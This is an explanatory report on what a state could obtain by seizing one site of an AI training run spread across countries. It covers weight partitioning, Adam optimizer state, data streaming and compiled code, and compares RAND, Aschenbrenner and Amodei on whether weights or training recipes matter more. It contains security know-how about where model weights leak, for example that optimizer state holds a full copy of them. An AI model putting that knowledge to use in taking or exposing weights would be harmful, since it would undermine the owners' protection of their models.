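# What a state learns by seizing an AI training site: optimizer state, data, code and staff

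## What a training site holds besides the model's weights

A large language model consists of an architecture and a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The architecture is the fixed plan by which a computer combines the weights with an input to produce an output, and training sets the weights. Training the largest models uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developers now spread some runs over several data centres. Each data centre that takes part is a training site. If the sites are in different countries, any of those countries could seize the site on its territory, and this report calls that country the host state. The owner, which is the company or consortium that runs the training, would then lose control of everything there. The host state might hold all of the weights or only some of them, depending on how the owner had divided the run.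 It would also find the working memory of the training algorithm, part of the training data, settings and logs, software, and perhaps some of the engineers.

There is no public record of a state seizing a site during a training run, so any estimate of what a state would gain must start from how companies train models and what they need on site to do it.

### How training works

Training proceeds in steps, and a large run takes a great many of them. In each step the program draws a batch, a small sample of the training data. The model predicts every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the batch from the tokens before it, and the program computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the predictions were. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and the rate at which a small change would alter the loss. Finally the optimizer, the algorithm that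 turns gradients into changes, updates the weights. In its simplest form the update is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · g(t)

where θ(t) stands for the weights at step t, g(t) for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. A learning-rate schedule raises and lowers η as the run goes on. Most developers use an optimizer called Adam or a variant of it, which replaces g(t) with a quantity based on running averages over earlier steps. Adam therefore needs memory of its own beside the weights, and the contents of that memory are the optimizer state.

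A checkpoint is a saved snapshot from which a training run can resume. It contains the weights, the optimizer state and a record of how far the run has got through the data. Large runs need checkpoints or a similar means of recovery because hardware fails often. Google's engineers met hardware failures several times an hour while training the models in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). For the earlier models in *Gemini* (2023), they kept redundant copies of the model's state in working memory and restarted failed machines from an intact copy. Unlike disks, working memory loses its contents when the power is cut. An owner that stores long-term checkpoints at home and uses only working memory for everyday recovery at a site abroad therefore leaves much less there after an abrupt shutdown.

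Developers divide training into two phases. Pretraining is the prediction exercise just described, over a very large and general body of data. Post-training turns the result into a usable assistant, using a smaller and more selective set of data. For *Gemini 2.5*, this data included paired instructions and responses, human preferences between answers, and examples of tool use. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the program strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that lets the company allocate pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation among its linked sites. What a host state obtained would therefore depend on which of these jobs the site had been doing, and a site that had only done pretraining might hold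 no post-training data.

### How an owner divides a run between sites

Companies train models across more than one site mainly because of electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 megawatts and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. They report that companies had already trained models across several data centres, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5.

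Training runs that span several sites usually use data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and works on different batches. The sites then combine their gradients so that all copies stay the same. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023, splitting the model among chips inside each large group of processors and running full copies in parallel across the groups. It used data parallelism across data centres again for Gemini 2.5. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), that run spent 93% of its time making useful progress. A host state that seized one site in such a run would normally get all of the weights.

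Combining gradients at every step takes fast links, and newer methods relax that. In DiLoCo, a technique from Google DeepMind, each of M sites trains alone for H steps with its own optimizer and its own share of the data. The sites then exchange only the change in their weights, averaged as

Δ = (1/M) · Σ [θₘ(t−H) − θₘ(t)]

where θₘ is the copy at site m. A second, "outer" optimizer applies Δ to the shared model. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed the need for sites to wait for one another: a central program keeps the shared weights and merges whatever arrives, one fragment of the model at a time. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, Douillard (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo*, the simulated bandwidth across eight data centres falls from 198 gigabits per second under ordinary data parallelism to 0.84. The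 team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model for real across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These sites all stood in one country, but Kryś and colleagues report that two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, had pretrained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. Every site in Decoupled DiLoCo still keeps a whole model. Its copy drifts a little from the shared one between merges, a difference that would hardly trouble a state that wanted to use it.

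Pipeline parallelism leaves much less at any one site. A language model is a stack of layers, and the owner gives each group of machines a consecutive run of them. The tutorial *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives the example of splitting GPT-3's 96 layers across 8 processors, with 12 layers on each. If the owner split them across sites in three countries instead, each site would hold 32 layers. Neighbouring sites exchange only intermediate results (activations), which go forward, and the matching gradients, which go back. A state that seized the middle site would have a third of the layers but neither end of the model, so it could not feed text in or read text out.

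Several research groups have designed pipelines that span distant data centres, chiefly to save bandwidth. *GeoTrain* (2026) and *GeoPipe* (2025) both favour pipelines over data parallelism across long distances because traffic occurs only at the stage boundaries. Decoupled DiLoCo weakens that reason because it lets data parallelism run over ordinary long-distance links with almost no loss of quality (64.1% average benchmark accuracy against 64.4%). An owner that put different layers in different countries today might well do it mainly to keep the model divided.

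Sharding cuts the weights, and usually the optimizer state, into slices held by different chips. In practice engineers keep all the slices of one copy close together. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes several copies of its smaller models, each sliced within its own group of machines, and in *Gemma* (2024) Google sliced the model within groups of 256 chips and synchronised full copies across groups. A site that houses such a group has every slice. If an owner did spread slices over several countries, the common form of sharding would still require each chip to gather a layer's full weights just before computing with it. Complete layers would pass through every site at every step, and a state that quietly recorded them for one step could assemble the model. A state that stopped the machines instead would have only its own slices and whatever weights the chips had last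 gathered. Tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer, is rarely used between countries because it needs very fast links throughout the calculation, as *CrossPipe* (2025) explains.

A host state gets only part of the weights if the owner has placed different layers in different countries, or has spread slices of the weights across sites and the state has not watched them being gathered. Neither arrangement appears in Google's published accounts of its large runs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further than a plain pipeline. Each participant holds one stage of the model, and the system periodically applies random reversible transformations at the boundaries between stages, so that stages captured before and after a change do not fit together. In experiments on models with billions of parameters, as many as 10,000 such changes caused no loss of performance,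 and recovering the full model from mismatched stages took about as much work as training it from scratch. This protects against someone who collects stages over time, but it does not make the data or software at a seized site any harder to read.

### Why the sites might stand in several countries

Companies may build frontier AI data centres abroad for commercial reasons. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, published in August 2026 by the American policy institute Brookings, contrasts slow grid connections, permitting delays and local opposition in the United States with cheap energy, quick approvals and subsidies elsewhere. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build such centres there. The paper lists their valuable contents as specialised chips, proprietary software, training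 data and weights. It warns that local law may compel companies to disclose data or alter operations, even in allied countries, and notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. This scoping paper is the first of a series due over nine months and leaves the ranking of these risks to later papers.

The other route is political. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches a joint project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The note is, by its author's account, closer to work in progress than to Forethought's usual publications. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries, for which the note suggests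 eight candidates. The project would encrypt the weights and give parts to each founder, and at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them. This is meant to stop any one country, above all the United States, from taking the result for itself. Each founder's leaders would also have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the same note, suggests splitting the weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, a cryptographic method in which anyone with fewer shares than a set threshold learns nothing about the secret. With nine founders and a threshold of six, five shares would reveal nothing, whereas someone holding a third of a model's layers could read and study them. The method suits weights in storage better than weights in use, because a training run needs readable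 weights somewhere inside the machines.

The note recommends very strong information security overall but proposes no comparable division of the data, the code or the training recipe (the recorded choices that produce a model, from data selection to settings and methods). Its historical model, the satellite organisation Intelsat, was more open with such things. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) recounts that Intelsat gave its members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. The paper suggests that an AI version might give full technical access to a small group of founders and less to everyone else. In that case, a founder that later seized its site would already know much of what was in it.

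### The host state and the operator

Data centres are often run by foreign companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects by number and 48% by investment value, the study's proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share was 27% by number and 56% by value. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the total value, so the true American shares could be higher. Their data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf agreements.

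When a foreign company runs a training site, the host state has jurisdiction over what happens on its territory, and the company's home state has jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues stress that neither claim amounts to control, which depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates. In a seizure, the host state has the police and the building. The operator may still have the passwords, service contracts and staff, and its home government can order it to withdraw all of them. The operator may also be a different company from the model's owner, in which case it could know the machines very well but know little about the training recipe.

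### What is on site, and what the owner can keep away

The table lists the main items apart from weights and chips. The last column assumes an owner that expects trouble and accepts some inconvenience.

| Item | Form | Can the site work without it? | How far the owner can keep it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer state | Numbers in chip memory that belong to the weights the site updates, with copies in checkpoints | No, if the site makes its own updates | Little during the run. Encrypted memory makes it harder to read, and storing checkpoints elsewhere leaves less on disk |
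| Data shards | The site's share of the text, images or tasks, on disk or in a short queue | It needs the next few batches and can do without the rest | Far, against a sudden seizure, by streaming. A state that records the batches as they come in still builds up a collection |
| Settings and logs | Configuration files, schedules, loss curves, records of faults | It needs the current values and can do without the history | Far, by remote operation, though records of machine faults and power use tend to stay |
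| Code | Source code, compiled programs, software that manages the machines | It can do without the source code but needs programs that run | Part of the way. Compiled programs leave out the engineers' explanations and still contain every operation |
| Staff | Technicians, and sometimes training engineers | It needs technicians and can do without researchers | Far, for engineers who can work from another country |

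Streaming means the owner keeps the dataset at home and sends each batch shortly before the site needs it. This is easy for text. Douillard and colleagues trained one of their models on a trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 4 terabytes, which a 2-gigabit-per-second link can carry in about four and a half hours. Images and video need far more bandwidth. In Douillard and colleagues' published design, each site loads data from its own assigned shard, so streaming from home would be an extra precaution.

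Compiling turns the source code that engineers write into instructions for a particular kind of chip. An owner can compile at home and ship only the instructions. These lack the names and comments that explain the code, as well as any trace of the alternatives that the engineers tried and dropped, but a skilled analyst can reconstruct much of the architecture from them. Google's approach suits this arrangement because a single program directed all the machines in every data centre during the *Gemini* runs, and that program need not sit in the country at risk. In Decoupled DiLoCo, by contrast, each site runs its own training loop and compiles its own model so that it can continue when others fail. An owner that makes its sites more self-sufficient is therefore likely to put more of the recipe in each.

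Some recent processors encrypt data whenever it leaves the chip package. The owner's server, which can be abroad, releases the keys only after a cryptographic check that the approved software is running. This stops an operator from covertly copying the memory over a weekend. It offers less protection against a state that can take the hardware to a laboratory, because the chip has to decrypt the data to compute with it.

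The optimizer state is the hardest item to remove. The owner could have the site send its gradients home and receive updated weights, but that would bring back the heavy traffic that DiLoCo was designed to avoid. Remote operation is also limited, because hardware fails several times an hour and somebody has to be in the building to replace parts.

### Three measures of worth

Three measures help to distinguish how the items in the table are useful to a state. The first is immediate capability, meaning what the state could do within days, without further training, on chips it already has or has just seized. A complete set of weights scores high on this measure, and a dataset alone scores zero.

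Researchers measure the computation a better method saves with a compute multiplier, the factor by which the method cuts the operations needed to reach a given level of performance. If the ordinary method takes C operations and the better one has a multiplier of k, the better one takes C/k operations and saves C · (1 − 1/k). Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. With a multiplier of 4, a state could get the result of a run of that size with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Multipliers for independent improvements are multiplied together, so 2 and 1.5 give a combined multiplier of 3.

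Time saved is how much earlier the state reaches a given capability. Part of it comes from computation saved. If a run would take twelve months on the state's chips, a multiplier of 4 cuts it to three and saves nine months. A state with four times as many chips would have needed only three months without the multiplier, so it saves a little over two. The rest is research time, the months the state's own engineers would have spent on failed experiments.

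## Three views of what a seizing state gains most from

People who write about stolen AI technology disagree about which part is most valuable. Some put the weights first, because a thief can use them immediately. Others put the training recipe first, because it could improve every model the thief trains afterwards. A third view is that neither is worth much to a state without enough chips, skilled people and time, and that it would get most of the ideas anyway.

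Nearly all of these writers have in mind a spy or hacker who secretly copies a complete set of weights, or a few pages of notes. A host state that seizes one site of a divided run, by contrast, may hold only some of the model's layers, but it has the machines as well as the files and does not have to smuggle anything out through the owner's network. The owner also learns of the loss at once.

### The case for weights

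The best-known case for weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. It describes weights as the end product of everything expensive in AI development: computation, training data and better methods. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 terabytes. Reproducing the weights would require all of these inputs. Someone who had the weights would need only the architecture, which an analyst might infer from them, and enough computation to run the model. RAND put the cost of running a model below half a cent per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

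Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, made the same argument in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. He said a thief would avoid spending at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. Asked whether newer models would soon make a stolen one obsolete, Nevo said this mattered for economic competition between countries, although a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. His main worry was that someone would use a model to do something terrible, and a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one appears. His ranking is therefore most convincing as a claim about immediate capability.

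RAND also concentrated on weights for the practical reason that companies have a better chance of protecting them. Weight files are very large, and most work with a model does not require free access to them. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many employees need to know it. RAND's choice of subject is therefore weaker evidence of relative value than it might seem. The report covers only the theft of weights, not of architecture, data or source code. The argument's main premise also fails if an owner has placed different layers in different countries, because the host state then holds only some of the layers and cannot run the model.

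Stolen weights might also help a state obtain the recipe indirectly. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog note that he says was hastily written, gives the example of a future OpenAI model that makes the company's own AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model before release could use it to speed up its own research and perhaps overtake OpenAI. In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, describes this as perhaps the scenario that worries him most. In his scenario, even a country far behind could use a stolen automated researcher to erase any American lead.

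In practice, the state would run many copies of the model, have them propose training methods, test the proposals on small models and keep whatever worked. Every test takes computation, so the gain depends on chips as well. Suppose that a share f of research time goes on waiting for experiments, and that the model makes the rest of the work m times as fast. The overall speed-up is then

S = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/m)

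With m = 5 and f = 0.5, research goes about 1.7 times as fast overall. A state with few chips would spend more of its time waiting and would gain less than the company that built the model.

Banerjee expects that without this kind of help, a thief would learn the architecture from the weights but little else about how the company trained the model. The exception would be a model trained on the company's internal documents, because the thief could ask the model about them. A commenter on the note doubted that companies train models on such documents.

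### The case for the recipe

Aschenbrenner ranks the recipe first for the models of his day. He writes that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe would not do much for China, whereas stealing the leading companies' algorithmic secrets would be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He reasons that better methods improve efficiency by about half an order of magnitude (roughly 3.2 times) a year, and that American companies would be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. At that rate, a two-year lead is equivalent to 10 times as much compute and a four-year lead to 100 times as much, which matches the range he suggests.

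He thought some secrets would be worth more than any multiplier. Developers were running out of fresh text to train on, and he expected that adding chips alone would soon stop helping. The companies were looking for ways past this limit, including reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text. A country without those methods would be unable to make further progress, however many chips it had.

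Aschenbrenner compared secrets with chips, and in particular with American export controls, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese companies. He did not compare secrets with part of a model in a foreign data centre. His ranking also depends on the date. He thought secrets needed protection immediately because companies were already working out the methods for the most advanced future systems, while the weights would become critical once a model could do AI research.

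In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at an event held by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. The transcript, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, contains no calculation of the figure, but a small change could be worth that much. Under the formula C · (1 − 1/k), a multiplier of only 1.11 saves $100 million on a billion-dollar training run. Ten independent changes of that size would give a combined multiplier of about 2.9.

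Amodei's figure may be right, but he has a commercial interest in it because Anthropic owns secrets of this kind. He made the remark while asking the American government for more help in protecting AI companies from industrial espionage, and he also called for export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. In the same conversation he urged the United States to build data centres at home or in allied countries, because countries with divided loyalties could "abscond with a datacenter" and side with China. He did not discuss what such a country would learn from the data centre.

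*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published two years after its report on weights, compares the theft of weights with the theft of algorithmic insights. Nevo co-wrote both reports. The paper defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These include the training recipe and methods for running finished models, but not weights, raw datasets or chips. Stolen weights give the thief a model to use at once, while a stolen insight can improve several generations of models and be adapted to different machines.

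Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained the technique before its publication would not have had a usable model, but it could have made every later model it trained more useful. They conclude that certain insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model, because they give the capacity to build frontier models and not just to use one. In their view, this value depends on what the thief can do with the insight.

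### What RAND's experts judged

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets on how feasible each attack method was for different kinds of attacker and how well various security measures would work. The researchers also held eight interviews and searched the literature. Only one participant was listed as an expert in AI research, compared with four in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in espionage that works through people. The group was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a leaked secret would help someone build a model.

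The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the earlier report on weights, and most of the six new ones involve watching, listening or getting people to talk. Unlike terabytes of weights, a valuable idea can leak in a short conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. The catalogue also includes military takeover, which the study covers in two sentences, noting that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. The study does not examine what an army could learn from a captured training site.

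Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by six properties. The first four in the table affect how hard an insight is to protect, and the last two affect its value to a thief. The right-hand column applies the properties to a seizure, which the study does not do.

| Property | Question | At a seized training site |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | How much information does the insight contain? | Size protects less than it does against a spy, because the state can copy a large body of code at leisure |
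| Access | How many employees need it for their work? | An owner that runs the site remotely can keep most of these people abroad |
| Medium and location | Is it in code, documents, weights or people's heads? | The state gets what is on the machines, and gets what people know only if they stay and cooperate |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from how the system behaves? | The seizure adds nothing if the state could already infer it |
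| Transferability | Does it work with other models, chips and tasks? | Code written for the owner's chips helps most if the state can keep those chips running |
| Shelf life | How long before others discover it or something better replaces it? | The value falls while the state is still working out what it has |

Because a short conversation can reveal so much, the main recommendation is to divide knowledge so that few people or systems hold all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary company whose training recipe saves hundreds of millions of dollars in computation. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data. With no precautions, a colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

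The study then replays the scene at five levels of security:

- At level 1, the company encrypts its communications and keeps logs, but any employee can still open the recipe.
- At level 2, the team that owns the recipe sends Chen a summary of what she needs.
- At level 3, each team has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreements. A researcher prepares a summary without the techniques or settings and sends it through a monitored channel.
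- At level 4, each team's data has separate encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of Chen's servers learns nothing about the recipe itself.
- At level 5, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, share no staff and pass summaries across on removable media under a two-person rule.

A national border could separate compartments. A state that seized a site used only for preparing data would then find Chen's summary but not the recipe. Keeping the recipe out of a training site is harder, because the machines there have to execute it.

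Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not assess or quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. They suggest that theft could save a rival years of progress, but this is a judgement about what is plausible, and the value of the recipe in their fictional example is invented.

### An attempt at numbers

They cite Dean (2025), *Security Forecast*, as an example of a more quantitative approach. *Security Forecast* is a supplement to *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. It adapts RAND's security levels and rates the protection of weights and secrets separately. For secrets, the test is whether a company can stop an attacker from taking more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes it produced in the past month. For weights, the attacker has to copy a frontier model within two months, which Dean treats as moving about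 2 terabytes a month. Dean says the required data rates differ by a factor of about a million, but 2 terabytes is two billion times as much as 1 kilobyte.

That difference makes secrets far easier to steal for a spy who has to send files out unnoticed, but it hardly matters to a host state that has the disks. Much of the concern about secrets in the security literature comes from how easily they leak, and that part of the argument does not apply to a seizure.

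Dean expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have broad access to recent secrets in 2026, and up to 1% of them, or about 20 people, to leak to the other side. Dean expected the number with access to fall to about 100 by the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner likewise thought that only dozens of people at a company needed the key details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access at the time.

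These figures estimate how much would leak and through whom, but not how much the thief would gain. Dean's scenario does imply a ranking, with weights first. In it, American companies guard their secrets poorly throughout 2026, yet China remains about six months behind. The gap narrows significantly only when China steals the complete weights of the most advanced American model in early 2027. This outcome is an assumption of the scenario, so it isn't independent evidence for ranking weights first.

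Events have not yet tested this forecast, because the imagined theft is set in February 2027, which is still ahead. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment, found that AI was progressing at 58% to 66% of the pace the scenario described. That result concerns AI progress in general and does not show whether the security estimates were right. If the theft were delayed at the same rate, it would happen about 34 months after April 2025 instead of 22, in early 2028.

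### The case that neither is worth much alone

Support for this position comes largely from conditions that people attach to one of the other two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computation, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A thief without these could sell the recipe to someone better equipped, or use it to fill one particular gap. Limited computation would still hold a state back. If it can run 10²⁴ operations and obtains a multiplier of 10, it can match an ordinary run of 10²⁵, which is only a hundredth of the threshold in Forethought's draft treaty.

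Banerjee applies the same reasoning to weights. A country such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. If freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the frontier, a state gains little by stealing a frontier model.

Seizure weakens the objection about chips because the state also captures some chips, although it may struggle to keep them running without the operator.

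The claim that ideas spread anyway has gained support since 2024. Aschenbrenner expected the leading American companies to pull far ahead as they stopped publishing, if they kept their secrets from leaking. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades his prediction of a lasting American lead in algorithms as wrong. The post puts two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, about three to six months behind the best proprietary ones and credits them with real innovations in architecture. Reinforcement learning was among the methods Aschenbrenner most wanted to keep from China, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own paper on using it to train reasoning models. Two months later, Amodei told CFR that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to match the engineering innovations of the American leaders.

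The small gap may mean that Chinese companies found the methods themselves, or that the secrets leaked, as Aschenbrenner feared they would. In either case, a seizure adds less because the state may already know much of what it finds. His account of lax security, with employees talking at parties and screens visible through office windows, is therefore also a reason to expect less from a captured site. But models can perform similarly even when their methods differ, because a developer can partly catch up by training on a stronger model's answers without learning how that model was built.

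DeepSeek also shows how much a developer needs besides ideas. Its widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covered only the final training run of one model, not earlier research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Amodei concluded that chips remain decisive, since with any given method a developer who spends more on them gets a better model. None of these writers calls stolen know-how worthless to a state that has the means to use it.

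### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a saving. RAND counts what it cost to produce the stolen model, whereas Aschenbrenner counts what better methods would save on models the thief has yet to train. Suppose that a state plans n training runs, each costing C with its present methods. Complete weights save it at most the cost of one run, C, if the stolen model is as good as the one it wanted. A recipe with multiplier k saves

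n · C · (1 − 1/k)

With k = 2, the recipe saves half of C on a single run and 1.5 C on three. It saves more than the weights only if the state keeps training new models and would not soon have found the same methods itself. The formula leaves out the time until the first new model is ready, when the state could already be using the complete weights. An incomplete set of weights may save much less than C, or nothing until the state replaces the missing part.

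The writers also differ on how much a captured item is worth without the people who made it. Nevo regards the expertise needed to run a stolen model as minor compared with what it took to produce one. Amodei's point that a valuable secret can be just a few lines of code suggests that a competent stranger could copy it and use it straight away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe some insights that fit into a few sentences and others that take tens of thousands of lines of code, and they count knowledge that exists only in experts' minds as a separate form. A state can do without the owner's engineers if most of a recipe's value lies in its short secrets, but it will gain less from the files alone if the value lies in knowing why the settings were chosen and what to do when a run goes wrong.

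Stolen weights lose commercial value as better models appear, but the model can still do whatever it could do on the day of the theft. A stolen method loses its advantage once others discover or publish it, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say could take anything from weeks to years. Methods are therefore worth most if the leading companies keep them secret and the host state works quickly. Delay matters less for weights if the state wants one particular ability than if it wants to compete with the newest models.

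All of these judgements depend on how much computing power the state has. A state with enough chips to run a large model but not to train one can use complete weights but can do little with a training recipe. A state with enough chips to train one can use the recipe in several ways, and may already have a model nearly as good as the one it seized. Estimates of the state's computing power also have to include the seized chips, which none of these writers considers, and allow for how long the state could operate them against the owner's wishes.

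## What the optimizer state reveals and what it saves

None of the writers discussed above puts a separate value on the optimizer state. A host government would nearly always find some of it. It usually takes up several times as much memory as the weights, but most of it either duplicates the weights or reflects only the last few dozen steps of training.

### How Adam works

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed keeping two running averages for every weight, which they called moment estimates. At each step t the optimizer takes the gradient g(t) and computes

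m(t) = β₁ · m(t−1) + (1 − β₁) · g(t)

v(t) = β₂ · v(t−1) + (1 − β₂) · g(t)²

The first moment estimate, m, averages the gradient itself, and the second, v, averages its square. The settings β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how slowly old values fade. Both averages start at zero and so are too small at first. Adam corrects this with a divisor that approaches 1 as training goes on:

m̂(t) = m(t) / (1 − β₁ᵗ)

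v̂(t) = v(t) / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

The weights then change by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · m̂(t) / (√v̂(t) + ε)

where θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate, as before, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AdamW, a common variant for large models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A setting called weight decay, λ, controls by how much.

Suppose the gradient for one weight stays at 0.001 for many steps. Then m̂ and √v̂ are both 0.001, their ratio is 1, and the weight moves by the full learning rate each time. If the gradient alternates between 0.001 and −0.001, m̂ stays close to zero while √v̂ stays at 0.001, and the weight hardly moves. Adam therefore takes large steps where recent gradients have the same sign and small ones where their signs differ. Multiplying all the gradients by a thousand would barely change the steps, because the factor cancels in the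 ratio.

### How much of the training the averages reflect

Substituting the formula for v into itself repeatedly gives a weighted sum of all past squared gradients:

v(t) = (1 − β₂) · Σ β₂^(t−i) · g(i)², summed over i from 1 to t

The latest squared gradient has a weight of 1 − β₂, and each step further back multiplies the weight by β₂. In a plain average of n values, each has a weight of 1/n. Setting 1/n equal to 1 − β₂ gives n = 1/(1 − β₂), the usual measure of the averaging window. The last n steps account for 1 − β₂ⁿ of the total weight.

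*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so the windows were 10 and 20 steps long. For most of the run, each batch contained 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens, or 63 million tokens. The last 20 steps supply 64% of v but used only 1.26 billion tokens, or 0.0085% of the 14.8 trillion in the whole run. The last 90 steps supply 99% of v and used 0.04% of the tokens.

Kingma and Ba suggested a β₂ of 0.999, which gives a window of 1,000 steps, still only 0.4% of the run at DeepSeek's batch size. The moment estimates therefore record what the model was learning when the state stopped the machines. If the owner had just switched to a new kind of data, the estimates would contain almost nothing about the old kind.

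### Size, and the copy of the weights inside

Large runs do much of their arithmetic with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which are fast to process but too coarse for storing small weight updates. In DeepSeek-V3's last training steps, for example, the learning rate had fallen to 7.3 × 10⁻⁶. Near a weight of 0.006, neighbouring values in the common 16-bit format BF16 are about 3 × 10⁻⁵ apart, so a typical update at that learning rate would be lost to rounding. The optimizer therefore keeps its own copy of the weights in 32 bits and applies the updates there.

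*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) calculates the memory this arrangement needs. Engineers still use its figures, as in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). The right-hand column applies these figures to a trillion-parameter model.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Total for a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
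| Optimizer state: 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimizer state: first moment, m | 4 | 4 TB |
| Optimizer state: second moment, v | 4 | 4 TB |
| All of the above | 16 | 16 TB |

The optimizer state takes up 12 terabytes, six times as much as the 16-bit weights. Developers can shrink it by storing the moments at lower precision. DeepSeek stored both moments in 16 bits, which reduces the state to 8 bytes per parameter, and noticed no loss of performance. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests with 8-bit and 4-bit moments on models of up to 350 million parameters.

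A third of the standard optimizer state, and half of DeepSeek's smaller version, is a copy of the weights. Anyone who has this copy can round it to 16 bits to get the working weights. An owner that wiped the weight files but left the optimizer state would not have protected the weights. The moments alone reveal much less, because they record recent gradients, not the weights.

What the host state gets also depends on how the owner divides the weights and optimizer state between machines. In the first stage of ZeRO, each machine keeps only a slice of the optimizer state but a full set of 16-bit weights, so a host state with just one slice of the optimizer state could still have the whole model. In the third stage, each machine permanently holds only a slice of everything. If the owner has placed different layers in different countries, the optimizer state at each site normally covers only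 the layers there, so it gives the host state a more precise copy of those layers but not the missing ones.

### What the saved file says about the run

A saved optimizer state also contains some settings. In PyTorch, a widely used software library for training models, the file normally includes the following for Adam:

- the number of steps taken
- the current learning rate
- β₁, β₂ and ε
- the weight decay
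- the moment estimates, whose shapes match those of the weights

The shapes indicate how many layers the model has and how wide they are. A state that has the weights knows this already.

Multiplying the step count by the batch size gives the number of tokens the model has processed, provided the counter was never restarted. The K2 team restarted it after 210,000 steps when training the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. After another 100,000 steps, the calculation would have given 3.4 trillion tokens, but the model had processed 10.4 trillion.

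The weight decay can even hint at how long the owner meant to train. For four of its models, the K2 team chose the decay by a rule that links it to the learning rate η, the number of active parameters N, the batch size in tokens B and the planned number of steps T. Solved for T, the rule is

T = B / (N · (η · λ · c)²)

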